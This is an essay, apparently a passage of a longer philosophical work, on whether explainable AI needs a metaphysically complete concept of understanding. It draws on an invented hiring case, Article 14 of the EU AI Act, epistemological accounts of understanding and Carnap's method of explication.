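# Must a concept of understanding be metaphysically complete to be useful for explainable AI?

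## Why explainable AI needs a concept of understanding

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. It exists because many AI systems are opaque, meaning that the people who use them or are affected by their decisions cannot tell how a given input led to a given output. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contrasts such systems with a simple statistical model. A manager can follow the simple model and defend decisions based on it to shareholders or a regulator, but usually can't do the same with machine learning, where a program works out its own rules from data. Some XAI methods show which parts of an input most influenced a decision, and others state what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

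In explainable AI, explanation is a means to understanding. An explanation that leaves its audience as puzzled as before has failed, however accurate it is, and the definitions that engineers use reflect this. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four published definitions of "explanation", all of which involve making something understandable or interpretable to somebody. Its own unified definition counts a piece of information as an explanation if it contributes to someone's understanding of the matter, given a context and a goal. That seems sensible, but it leaves "understanding" to be defined. Relying on the concept of explanation instead would not help much. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) argues that "explanation", as XAI researchers use the term, has no definitive meaning, and that they would do better to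 study the mental state they are trying to produce.

### A rejected application

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) use an invented case in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. A company uses an AI system to rank job applicants based on application data, such as résumés and cognitive ability test results. A hiring manager looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. One applicant, April, is ranked tenth, and the company rejects her.

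The people involved need to understand different things. April wants to know why the company turned her down, which is a question about a single output. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to find out whether, for example, her gender played a part. If the company is to hold the manager accountable for decisions based on the ranking, the manager needs to know more than why April came tenth, and may need to know how the system uses information about applicants in general. A developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code implements its decision making, in detail that would be of little use to April. Sam, an external auditor who checks the system against a chosen standard of fairness, has no special interest in April. He needs to assess the statistical properties of the system's outputs and be able to predict that they will keep meeting the standard.

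All four could truthfully say that they want to understand the system, but they may want different kinds of understanding, not just different amounts. A developer who can explain every step of the computation may still have no idea whether it was reasonable to rank April tenth, because judging that takes knowledge of the job as well as the software.

### From explanation to fairness

April's underlying concern is fair treatment, and Sam's is whether the company meets a standard. XAI researchers call such goals desiderata, meaning requirements that people want an AI system or its use to meet. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present XAI as indispensable for some desideratum. They listed 29 desiderata, from acceptance and accountability to usefulness and verification,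 and distinguished five classes of people who hold them: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who decide where to use a system.

Two groups of researchers have proposed that explanations of an opaque system serve further goals by improving people's understanding of it. In the model that Hoffman and colleagues propose, good explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, which is basically their understanding of it. This lets them trust the system to the right degree and perform well when they use it. Langer and colleagues extend the idea from trust and performance to desiderata in general, including fairness. In their model, an explanation method provides information about the system, a person engages with that information and understands the system better, and the change in understanding affects how far the desiderata are met. Context affects both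 of the later steps, so the same information may help one person understand the system but not another, and the same understanding may be enough in one setting but useless in another. If a desideratum remains unmet, the researcher adapts the explanation or picks a different method.

In this model, Langer and colleagues treat understanding as the means by which explanations bring about their other benefits, rather than as just one benefit among many. Its role in XAI is to connect explanations with goals such as fairness, accountability and oversight.

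When these researchers wrote, there was little evidence that XAI achieves its aims. Hoffman and colleagues present their chain as a hypothesis. Most of the publications in Langer and colleagues' table claim that XAI helps with a particular desideratum without testing the claim. For trust, which has the longest entry, the table lists two publications with positive evidence, three with mixed evidence and six with inconclusive evidence.

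The same paper also distinguishes two ways of satisfying a desideratum such as fairness. A system satisfies it *substantially* when the system is fair, and *epistemically*, for a particular person, when that person is in a position to tell whether the system is fair. Either can happen without the other. The hiring system may be fair while April has no means of finding out. Or April may learn from an explanation that the system marked her down for being a woman, which tells her that the system is unfair but doesn't make it any fairer. Explanations mostly help with epistemic satisfaction. They can help with substantial satisfaction too, but often only indirectly, as when a developer uses what an explanation revealed to repair the system.

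Some desiderata are more closely tied to understanding. The better a user understands an output, the more autonomously she can decide what to do about it, so an explanation that helps her understand also gives her some of the autonomy that people wanted. The tie is closer still for human oversight. Speith and colleagues give it as an example of a desideratum whose substantial satisfaction requires understanding, because you cannot ensure oversight of a system unless certain people understand it.

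This difference affects how much harm a faulty concept of understanding could do. If understanding is only a means to fairness, Sam can still check the outcomes, however anyone defines "understand". It is much less clear how to check independently when understanding is part of the goal, because whoever decides what counts as understanding also partly decides whether the goal has been met. The concept is hard to drop for the same reason. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has suggested that researchers skip psychological notions such as understanding and pursue the desiderata directly, but this is easier to do for fairness than for oversight.

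### What an unclear concept costs

Speith and colleagues trace four problems to the lack of clarity about what it means to understand an AI system.

The most mundane reason is that disciplines talk past one another. Ethicists and legal scholars demand that people understand AI systems, for the sake of fairness or legal liability, and computer scientists publish methods meant to improve understanding. Suppose a computer scientist shows that participants in a study predict the hiring system's rankings more accurately after seeing a certain kind of explanation. A lawyer reads that the method improves understanding and concludes that April can now contest her rejection. Neither has misused the word, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because being able to predict that April would come tenth is different from being able to judge whether she should have.

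A second problem is that accounts of understanding can be hard to test. Philosophers still dispute what understanding is, and their accounts often appeal to a person's internal states, such as how she manipulates mental representations. Such an account may well be true, but a researcher comparing two explanation methods cannot observe mental representations. If the account comes with no empirical measure, she has no target to design for and no way to score the methods. Speith and colleagues limit this objection to usefulness and do not rule out that these accounts capture something important about the nature of understanding.

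The last link of the model leads from understanding to desiderata. Researchers widely agree that a better understanding of AI systems will be beneficial, but it remains unclear how. For example, XAI might improve fairness because better understanding leads April to complain, Sam to conduct a critical audit, or the developer to make a repair. A study can't confirm that XAI improves fairness until someone specifies whose understanding should improve, and of what. This may partly explain why claims about desiderata are common in the literature but rarely tested.

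The remaining problem is that people call for "sufficient understanding" as if it were one fixed quantity, when the requirements depend on who needs to understand which aspect of the system, and for which desideratum. Speith and colleagues give an example from European law that has changed since they wrote.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Speith and colleagues were commenting on the proposal for the Act, which they say appeals to "sufficient understanding". The phrase does not occur in the current version of the article. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations"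 of the system and to monitor its operation. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means.

This partly answers the complaint about context. Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and providers must enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". But the legislators left open what a hiring manager would have to know or be able to do for her understanding to count as proper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists when overseers sufficiently understand a system's limitations among the questions for which clear standards are still a challenge, and adds that developing compliance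 tests will also be complex.

The wording also leaves unclear whether proper understanding is an extra requirement on top of the other items on the list, most of which are things a person does, such as monitoring, interpreting, overriding and stopping. If understanding a system consists in abilities of this sort, the phrase more or less sums up the others, and a regulator can test for understanding by testing for the abilities. If understanding is something else, such as an inner grasp of how the system works, an overseer could pass every practical test and still fall short of what the law requires. The drafting slightly supports the second reading, since "properly understand" and "be able to duly monitor" are joined by an "and", but that is too little evidence to base a theory of understanding on.

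Hiring companies do not have to settle this yet. *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams, notes that recruitment is among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The rules for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that manufacturers build into regulated products.

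### Three claims

Speith and colleagues respond to the four problems by proposing to describe understanding by what a person can do with a system. They sort these abilities into six clusters, from recognising what an output means up to designing a system. They grant that this may not satisfy a philosopher with demanding standards, but write that their goal was "not to provide a metaphysical definition of understanding, but a useful conceptualization".

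A conceptualisation, in their sense, is a specific account of a concept that serves a research purpose and may leave out some aspects of the concept. By contrast, a metaphysically complete account would have to specify what understanding consists in, so it would cover every possible case of understanding and exclude anything that merely resembles it. With such an account and enough facts about April, Sam and the hiring system, we could always work out whether April and Sam each understand the system, however strange the circumstances.

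So, must a concept of understanding be metaphysically complete to be useful for XAI? It looks like a yes-or-no question, but people who answer "no" might have any of three claims in mind:

(a) An incomplete concept can be useful.

(b) XAI may settle for such a concept.

(c) Nothing in the metaphysics of understanding could change what XAI should do.

Claim (a) is the weakest, so a single example would establish it. If a researcher rejects a bad explanation method after checking whether people can predict the system's outputs, an incomplete concept has been useful to her. Claim (a) is also supported by the fact that none of the four problems obviously comes from a lack of metaphysics. For example, people who mean different things by "understanding" need a shared meaning, and a stipulated one might be enough.

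Claim (b) concerns what a field is entitled to do, which depends on more than whether a concept is useful. It also depends on what other concepts are available, how much effort it would take to keep looking for a better one, and what happens to people like April when the concept gives the wrong result. A concept might be good enough for comparing two prototypes in a laboratory but not for certifying that a hiring manager properly understands the system she oversees. Someone who thinks so accepts (a) but rejects (b), at least for certification.

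Claim (c) is far stronger than (a) or (b), because it would be refuted by a single case in which two theories of understanding require different explanations, or different tests of the people who receive them. The puzzle about Article 14 may be such a case. Claim (b) can be true even if (c) is false, because researchers can reasonably settle for a working concept while expecting that they will have to correct it later. Speith and colleagues seem to hold roughly this position. They assert (a), argue for (b) on the ground that abilities are the most suitable candidate for the role that understanding has in XAI, and never assert (c). They even hope that their work could inform a formal definition of understanding that takes more of the philosophical and psychological debate into account.

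## What a complete account of understanding would have to settle

Philosophical definitions usually aim at necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for understanding if nobody understands without meeting it, and sufficient if everybody who meets it understands. Explainable AI already has such a definition. Leue and colleagues, who note that there is no uniform definition of understanding, borrow the idea of abilities from Speith and colleagues. They stipulate that a person understands the thing explained if and only if she has one or more understanding-related abilities.

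Taken literally, this condition is very easy to meet. April can recognise that "10" is her rank, so she might already count as understanding the ranking. Even a revised condition that matched every possible case of understanding and nothing else would not be a metaphysically complete account, because we could use it to identify who understands but not to explain what their understanding consists in.

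Triangles show the difference between what a property consists in and what always accompanies it. A flat triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles. There can't be an exception, so you could identify every equilateral triangle with a protractor and never measure a side. But being equilateral consists in having equal sides, and the equal angles only follow from that. The difference matters in practice when you test other shapes. A long, thin rectangle has equal angles but unequal sides, so the protractor test would wrongly count it as equilateral.

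Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021), in *The Mark of Understanding*, call the feature that makes something a case of understanding its "mark" and distinguish it from symptoms. The most familiar symptom is the feeling of sudden insight. Hardly anyone proposes this feeling as the mark, since people often have it when they are mistaken and can understand things without it. Abilities appear in every philosophical account of understanding, but philosophers disagree about whether they are the mark or another symptom.

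### Knowing the cause of a fire

Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, has mostly dealt with knowing that something is the case. Epistemologists have only recently paid more attention to understanding, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. Much of their discussion concerns understanding why something happened, such as why a house caught fire.

Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, adapts a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A man comes home to find his house in flames. The fire marshal tells him that old 9-volt batteries from his smoke detectors sparked and set fire to the box he kept them in, and that in future he should put tape across the top. The man remembers putting his tongue on such a battery as a child and feeling a jolt. He can see how the fire started and how he could have prevented it. Later he tells his young daughter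 only that the house burned down because old batteries caught fire. She believes him, so she knows the cause, but most philosophers who discuss the case say she doesn't understand why the house burned down.

According to Stephen Grimm, such a person doesn't grasp how the outcome depends on other things. Grasping this means seeing what could not have been otherwise, and which changes would have led to which other changes. Someone who has grasped it can typically answer what James Woodward calls "what if things had been different?" questions. The father, unlike his daughter, can tell you that tape would have prevented the fire and that newspaper would have caught fire just as cardboard did. This account's main strength is that it explains how a person can have the right fact and still not understand. It also suggests why April might want to hear what would have had to be different for the company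 to interview her.

In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) defended the view that this grasp is a form of knowledge against most of the epistemologists who had written on the subject. A well-supported belief that is true only by luck falls short of knowledge, and part of his argument is that understanding can fail in the same way.

"Grasp" and "see" are metaphors, and Delarivière and Van Kerkhove complain that they cannot tell whether the ability to answer what-if questions is itself the grasp or only a sign of some further mental event. If grasping is passive seeing, a person could presumably grasp something without being able to do anything with it, which doesn't sound like understanding. If grasping includes being able to use what one sees, the ability seems to be the important part.

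Alison Hills makes the metaphor more definite. To grasp the relation between an outcome and its reason, she says, is to have that relation under your control, and this involves six abilities. Applied to the fire, someone who understands why the house burned down can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it burned down;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that the house burned down, or probably did, from the information that batteries sparked in a cardboard box;
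- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as one with newspaper instead of cardboard;
- give the right explanation when she learns that the house burned down;
- give the right explanation of a similar fire.

Hills argues that knowledge doesn't guarantee these abilities. You may know from a book that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, without being able to draw the connection yourself. Her list clearly improves on the metaphor, since one can check whether somebody has each ability. Hills favours the view that the abilities partly make up understanding, but she explicitly leaves open whether understanding gives rise to them instead. Until someone settles the matter, even a perfect list might only provide a way to measure understanding without explaining what it is.

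### Are these abilities a kind of know-how?

Many philosophers have inferred from lists like this one that understanding why something happened is a kind of know-how. They want to settle whether understanding amounts to more than knowing facts. Reductionists think that understanding why the house burned down is just knowing that it burned down because of the batteries. Paulina Sliwa, for example, holds that the daughter has some very limited understanding and that her father understands better because he knows more. Opponents reply that someone can know facts without being able to use them, just as someone can watch instructional videos without being able to centre clay on a potter's wheel.

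Sullivan agrees that abilities are part of what understanding is, but denies that they resemble the potter's. She relies on virtue epistemology, a theory on which knowing even a plain fact requires the ability to form true beliefs reliably and not by luck. Some of these abilities work automatically, such as the ability to see that a traffic light is red. Others involve judgment, such as a good detective's ability to tell which sources to trust. Both kinds produce ordinary factual knowledge, whereas the potter needs an ability to manipulate physical objects.

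Sullivan then works through Hills's six abilities and argues that factual knowledge already requires abilities of the same kind. Following an explanation means comprehending sentences, which the daughter had to do to learn about the batteries. Giving an explanation means answering a why-question, and she can already answer questions such as whether matches caused the fire. Drawing a conclusion from evidence takes the kind of judgment the detective has. Any genuine ability also works in slightly different conditions, so a person who can reach the right answer about this fire can also reach it about a similar one.

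This last step looks like the weakest. The daughter's belief is reliable in a sense, because if matches had caused the fire, her father would have told her so and she would have believed him. But that doesn't enable her to work out what would have happened with different batteries. She can be right in a range of similar situations because someone else does the reasoning, without being able to reason about them herself. So Hills's fourth and sixth abilities do seem to require more than knowing the cause, even if they have little in common with pottery.

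Sullivan argues that abilities alone don't show that understanding is know-how. She doesn't claim that this proves reductionism, since grasping might still be something other than believing a fact. If she is right, a philosopher can put abilities at the centre of an account of understanding without taking a position on what know-how is.

### Inside the head or out in the open

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) combines abilities with an inner state. He reasons that understanding a thing is somehow related to being able to manipulate it, but understanding is mental, so the manipulations it requires must be mental too. In his definition, a thinker understands an object if and only if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to produce another that would enable her to draw useful inferences about the object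 or manipulate it effectively. The context determines what counts as effective and which hypothetical circumstances matter.

Suppose the hiring manager has a rough mental picture of how the ranking system weighs experience against test results. She imagines April with two more years of experience, adjusts the picture, and correctly infers that April would have come fourth. On Wilkenfeld's account, she understands the system because she can do this kind of thing. The account also explains how people can understand things they cannot handle, such as a distant star, while keeping the connection between understanding and practice. Wilkenfeld intends it to be fully general, covering events, other people and works of art.

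Delarivière and Van Kerkhove object that the representation adds nothing. Wilkenfeld picks out the right representations by what they enable a person to do, so the abilities determine who understands. They propose that "S understands X" corresponds to "S possesses sufficient abilities appropriate to X in context C".

They argue that if understanding geometry were a private mental state, we would have no idea whether Euclid understood it, because nobody can look into his mind. They also argue that we cannot say which mental state is the right one for understanding, for instance, why the square root of 2 is irrational without asking what the state allows someone to do. If we found that an extremely competent mathematician had quite unexpected mental states, we would add those states to our list of appropriate ones rather than conclude that she fails to understand mathematics.

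The argument about evidence is not very strong on its own. Doctors detect many diseases by their effects, but the diseases are not the same thing as those effects. The argument about which states are appropriate is better, though someone who thinks understanding is an inner state can resist it too. We find the right key for a lock by seeing which one opens it, but the key is a piece of metal rather than an ability to open doors.

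One objection to the ability account is that people can perform well by luck or by rote. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that luck doesn't last when the circumstances change. Memorised answers don't help when someone asks for an analogy or asks what would happen if a step went wrong. On this view, a person who has only memorised the answers lacks further abilities, and we need not look for anything hidden behind those abilities. The account also allows that people can understand things they cannot articulate. Mathematicians can recognise a proof but find it notoriously hard to say what makes it one, and it would be odd to conclude that they don't understand the concept of proof.

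This account answers the question Hills left open by identifying understanding with the abilities, but it doesn't supply the full conditions for understanding. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove deny that there is a single exhaustive list of relevant abilities, since these vary with the subject and the aims of the people studying it. Until someone specifies which abilities are "appropriate" for a hiring manager and how many are "sufficient", we can't use the formula to determine whether a particular manager understands the ranking system.

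Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, give an example that might divide those who think understanding is an inner state from those who think it is an ability. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the distance in a table of observations and gets 83% of the test cases right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is distance, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is time. The formula ignores air resistance, and the program gets only 76% right. If understanding consists in performance on this test, the program with the table has the deeper understanding. If performance is only evidence of understanding, the program with the formula may understand more deeply, because the formula represents how distance depends on time.

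A defender of the ability account doesn't have to credit the table with understanding, because the table would fail a wider test that included times for which it has no entry. But one can imagine a table so large that it matches the formula on every test anybody could set. Ned Block used a similar thought experiment, in which a system built on look-up tables might mimic intelligence while lacking understanding. Nobody is likely to build such a table, and a researcher comparing two explanation methods can ignore it. A metaphysically complete account has to cover every possible case, including this one, where it matters whether understanding consists in an inner state or in what one can do.

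### How demanding an account can be

Philosophers also differ over how much understanding they are trying to define. Kareem Khalifa's minimal understanding requires only that a person believe an approximately true explanation, so the daughter in the fire case presumably has it. A person at the top of his scale has understanding that nobody could possibly improve on. Christoph Kelp describes maximal understanding as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of a phenomenon.

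Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, accept Kelp's description in outline but think it too far removed from scientific practice. They propose that a person ideally understands a phenomenon by means of a theory only if:

- the theory represents the phenomenon accurately enough;
- the theory is intelligible to her;
- she is in a position to extract enough truths from it;
- she has reasonable grounds for endorsing it;
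- it fits with the other things she believes and accepts.

To find a theory intelligible in this sense, a person must be able to apply it and also know what the world would be like if it were true, including what things would be made of.

Accuracy and extracting truths are separate conditions because scientists often learn true things from partly false models. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that molecules exert no forces on each other, which isn't true of any real gas. A physicist who knows which parts of the model are fictional can use it without forming false beliefs about real gases.

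The condition on reasonable grounds excludes some people who are careful and right. In one of Hubert and Malfatti's examples, a doctor in January 2020 examines a patient with a cough and a runny nose, rules out pneumonia and bronchitis, and correctly diagnoses a seasonal cold. A few hours earlier, the World Health Organization had alerted doctors that COVID-19 could cause the same symptoms, but she missed the message because her Wi-Fi was down. Her grounds were good given what she had considered, but ideal understanding also requires grounds that are good given all the information available.

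Hubert and Malfatti illustrate fit with Einstein, who could apply quantum mechanics expertly. But on some interpretations, the theory conflicts with the principle that objects directly influence only their immediate surroundings, and Einstein would not give up other theories that respect this principle. Hubert and Malfatti conclude that he did not ideally understand quantum mechanics. We shouldn't expect many hiring managers to meet this standard for a ranking system.

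Hubert and Malfatti intend their ideal as a standard for judging how close people come to it, not as a minimum requirement. Their list of five conditions is demanding, but it is still not metaphysically complete. They suggest that the conditions together are enough for a particularly deep level of understanding, but they leave room for further conditions on the ideal and do not work out how much of each a person needs to understand something to a lesser degree.

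Their list extends an earlier proposal that had only two standards. In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) argues that understanding is closely tied both to representing the world accurately and to abilities. He treats accuracy and intelligibility (which he defines so that it entails abilities) as independent standards for evaluating a person's understanding. He thinks philosophers on each side of the debate had mistaken one standard for the only one.

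For example, the developer of the hiring system may have an exact description of it that is too long for her to predict any ranking without running the code. The manager may have a crude rule of thumb that is wrong about how the system works but usually predicts the ranking. The developer does better on accuracy and the manager on ability, so there may be no overall answer to which of them understands the system better.

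I find it natural to ask whether this settles the dispute between inner states and abilities.

Standards for judging how well someone understands a subject do not define understanding, just as you can rate cars for speed and comfort without saying what a car is. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) goes a little further by adding a necessary condition: the person must be sufficiently committed to a theory of the subject. How well she understands the subject then depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how justified her commitment is. The context determines how much of this she needs for us to say outright that she understands.

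### Points still in dispute

The author of a metaphysically complete account would have to settle at least four questions on which philosophers still disagree.

A complete account would have to settle whether understanding is an inner state or an ability. Hybrid accounts require both, and some philosophers think that conscious experience is essential as well. Linda Zagzebski holds that you cannot understand something without understanding that you understand it. Grimm rejects this, as do Hubert and Malfatti, who point out that people very often think they understand something when they don't.

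Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding requires truth or only usefulness. Factivity is the thesis that it requires truth, or something close to it. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers reject factivity, arguing that people can gain understanding from wildly false theories, such as the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Hubert and Malfatti reply that a modern chemist can extract truths from this theory, because a burning substance does lose something, namely some of its electrons. Even if so, this doesn't obviously help the chemists who believed in phlogiston and had never heard of electrons. The dispute matters for XAI methods that explain a complicated system with a simpler, partly inaccurate model.

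It is also unclear whose abilities or inner states count. Chen and colleagues distinguish a system on its own from one with access to outside resources, and both from a group that may understand something no single member does. They apply the same distinctions to people, asking for instance whether graduates understand logic with pencil and paper and whether the scientific community understands consciousness. A hiring manager may be able to predict a system's rankings only with an explanation tool open. Perhaps she understands the system with the tool's help, or perhaps only she and the tool together understand it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove could cite only one article that explicitly covers what it takes for understanding to belong to a subject.

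Finally, there may be several kinds of understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls it a "protean concept". Philosophers commonly distinguish understanding that there is a housing crisis, understanding why there is one, and understanding the crisis as a whole. Some doubt that the first differs from knowing that there is a crisis, and Grimm thinks the other two differ mainly in scope. Chen and colleagues allow for several senses of understanding, such that someone can understand in one sense but not another. If there are such separate senses, Wilkenfeld's account and the ability account might each be right about a different kind, and April's question about her rejection might need a different account from the developer's question about the system.

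## Concepts made for a purpose

People judge concepts partly by what they can do with them. Rudolf Carnap, a German-American philosopher of science, turned this practice into a method he called explication, which he described most fully in a 1950 book on probability. Philosophers who dispute whether understanding is an inner state or an ability usually assume that the question has a right answer and that a good account of understanding gives it. If Carnap's method is sound, XAI researchers may be able to adopt a concept of understanding before anyone has settled what understanding is.

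### From "fish" to a zoological term

Explication means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) explains it with one of Carnap's examples, the everyday concept of a fish.

A zoologist who wants to explicate the concept of fish first has to make clear which concept she means, because the word "fish" covers a kind of food as well as a kind of animal. She sets the food aside and describes some clear cases. Trout and cod are fish, horses are not, and in ordinary speech whales once were. She doesn't try to define the concept exactly, because it isn't exact. She then introduces a replacement, which Carnap called *piscis*, and states the rules for using it in biological terms. Brun simplifies the rule to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", but this includes sea turtles, so a working zoologist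 would need a longer one.

Carnap gave four criteria for judging a replacement concept, which it can meet to different degrees. The first is similarity, which means that people must be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. *Piscis* meets this criterion because it still covers trout, cod and sharks. It excludes whales, but Carnap allowed considerable differences where they serve the purpose. The second is exactness. *Piscis* is more exact than "fish", since anyone who can recognise a backbone can tell that a starfish doesn't qualify.

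The third criterion, fruitfulness, gives zoologists their reason to make the change. A scientific concept is fruitful if scientists can use it to state many laws or generalisations. As long as whales count as fish, a zoologist has to add an exception when saying that fish have gills or that they don't suckle their young. The last criterion is simplicity, which Carnap used to choose between candidates that do well enough on the other three.

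According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the common-sense concept of fish did apply to whales, and reclassifying them happened to be useful for biological research. Earlier speakers had not misapplied their own word, and the old concept is still perfectly good for a fishmonger. So it makes little sense to call *piscis*, the zoologists' concept, the correct account of what a fish is. It can only be more or less adequate for its role in the theory.

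### Explication, analysis and operational definition

Most philosophical accounts of understanding, such as accounts of what the daughter in the fire case lacks, are closer to conceptual analysis, in which a philosopher tries to describe a concept that people already have. A clear counterexample refutes an analysis. If people agree that a vast look-up table understands nothing, an account that implies it understands falling bodies is wrong. For an explication, the same counterexample shows only that the new concept departs from the old one, which leaves open whether the departure does any harm.

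Counterexamples still have some force because of the similarity criterion. A concept would be a bad explication of understanding, however exact, if it implied that most people who obviously understand a system don't understand it.

Astronomers had to make a choice of this kind after they discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. They could not work out whether Eris was the tenth planet by reflecting on the word "planet", because the word had no accepted definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts that the International Astronomical Union ruled in 2006 that a planet orbits the sun, is massive enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

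Brun denies that any explication is just a definition, so on his view the astronomers did more than define their term. A definition can report how people already use a word or stipulate a new use, and he argues that no definition can be a compromise between the two. Explications often include a stipulated definition, but someone who offers one also proposes that the new concept can replace an old one, and it may turn out to be a poor substitute.

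An operational definition identifies a concept with a way of measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made this idea famous in 1927, when he wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). He accepted some odd consequences, claiming in a passage reproduced in NYU lecture notes on the history of temperature that saying how many light years away a star is is conceptually an entirely different thing from saying that a goal post is 100 metres away, because we measure the two differently. He thought that, strictly, each set of operations should have its own name.

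Explications can involve tests too. Mineralogists explicate hardness by finding out which minerals scratch which. But Carnap's criteria give reasons to prefer one test of hardness to another, whereas for a strict operationalist a different test measures something else.

XAI studies need operationalisations, meaning rules about which performance counts as evidence of understanding. These commit a researcher to much less than an operational definition, which would equate understanding with a score on her test. She may count the manager's correct predictions about the hiring system as evidence of understanding without accepting that definition.

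### Speith and colleagues' conceptualisation

Speith and colleagues use a method closely related to explication. A conceptualisation in their sense may be incomplete, and it doesn't have to replace the old concept. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, calls it partial explication when a theorist introduces a new concept but may keep using the old one beside it. In a full explication, the theorist drops the old concept from her theory but can still use it in ordinary life, as when a physicist says at dinner that the potatoes are warmer than the carrots. Speith and colleagues similarly prefer to clarify the different uses of "understanding" in XAI rather than stop people using the word.

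In a footnote, they compare their own criteria with Carnap's. Their requirement that a conceptualisation draw on earlier research in several disciplines corresponds to similarity. Their other requirements, that it be versatile, measurable and linked to desiderata, correspond to fruitfulness. They don't mention exactness or simplicity.

The correspondence is fairly loose. Carnap compared a new concept with the one it replaces, while Speith and colleagues compare theirs with what philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have written about understanding. This is sensible, since researchers in these fields have to work together, but it means that April's ordinary idea of understanding influences theirs only if one of the fields has already captured it. Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helped to formulate laws and generalisations, and a concept of understanding could be versatile,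 measurable and linked to fairness without yielding a single generalisation about people and AI systems. A regulator might care most about exactness. If she learns that understanding involves being able to predict a system's outputs, she still doesn't know how many outputs a hiring manager has to predict correctly.

### Does the new concept change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known objection to Carnap's method in 1963. Suppose someone says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart, and you hand him a physiology textbook. According to Strawson, philosophers make the same mistake when they answer a question about an everyday concept by laying down rules for an exact scientific one. He argued that this changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved.

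Pinder thinks critics have underrated this objection by focusing only on its rhetoric. Strawson's underlying point is that people use language for many things besides science, such as pleading in court, judging each other's characters and describing how things feel, and that the concepts they use for these purposes produce their own puzzles. For example, if the same object can feel warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really neither. A thermometer reading won't settle this, because the puzzle is about warmth as we feel it. On Pinder's reading, Strawson thought that to solve such a puzzle you must both find where the reasoning goes wrong, or why the strange conclusion is acceptable, and explain why it seemed otherwise. A new concept that doesn't give rise to the puzzle may help with neither task.

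Strawson also objected to choosing a new concept that stays very close to the old one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, a philosopher must relate the new concept to the old one to show that it is worth having, which requires a fairly exact grasp of the old one. But if she can get an exact grasp of the old concept, it is unclear why she needs a new one.

Carnap replied that many traditional problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it is no loss if they disappear when someone restates them precisely. He may be right about some philosophical puzzles, but April's question about why the company rejected her doesn't come from vague language. If a new concept made that question impossible to ask, she would lose something.

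A more promising reply is that researchers keep to the subject as long as the new concept does the old one's job. Both Brun and Pinder interpret Carnap's similarity criterion in roughly this way, and W. V. Quine gave what may be the clearest example. Mathematicians write (2, 5) for the numbers 2 and 5 in that order, as with coordinates on a map. Quine thought that such an "ordered pair" has to meet just one condition:

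(x, y) = (z, w) only if x = z and y = w.

The ordinary set {2, 5} can't serve as the ordered pair (2, 5), because it is the same set as {5, 2}. Kazimierz Kuratowski instead defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This makes (2, 5) the set {{2}, {2, 5}} and (5, 2) the set {{5}, {2, 5}}, which are different because only the first has {2} as a member. Other definitions work equally well, and it would be strange to insist that a pair of map coordinates had been a set of sets all along. But this doesn't matter, because mathematicians only need an ordered pair to meet the condition. If understanding were like this, XAI researchers could ignore its nature completely.

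### Who says what the job is?

It was easy to say what ordered pairs were for. In other cases, Quine let the person doing the explication choose which functions of the old expression to keep, guided by the interests connected with its actual use. That gives her a lot of freedom, because if her new concept can't do something that the old one did, she can always say that it never needed to.

Speith and colleagues want their concept to fill the role "commonly attributed to understanding in XAI", and they base their criteria on their own knowledge of the field. XAI researchers are well placed to say what XAI research needs, but legislators, hiring managers and rejected applicants also use the word "understand", and some of them rely on what the researchers find. Suppose researchers defined understanding as the ability to predict a system's rankings. That definition might suit their research,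 but a legislator who wanted overseers to notice unreasonable rankings might mean something different by the word.

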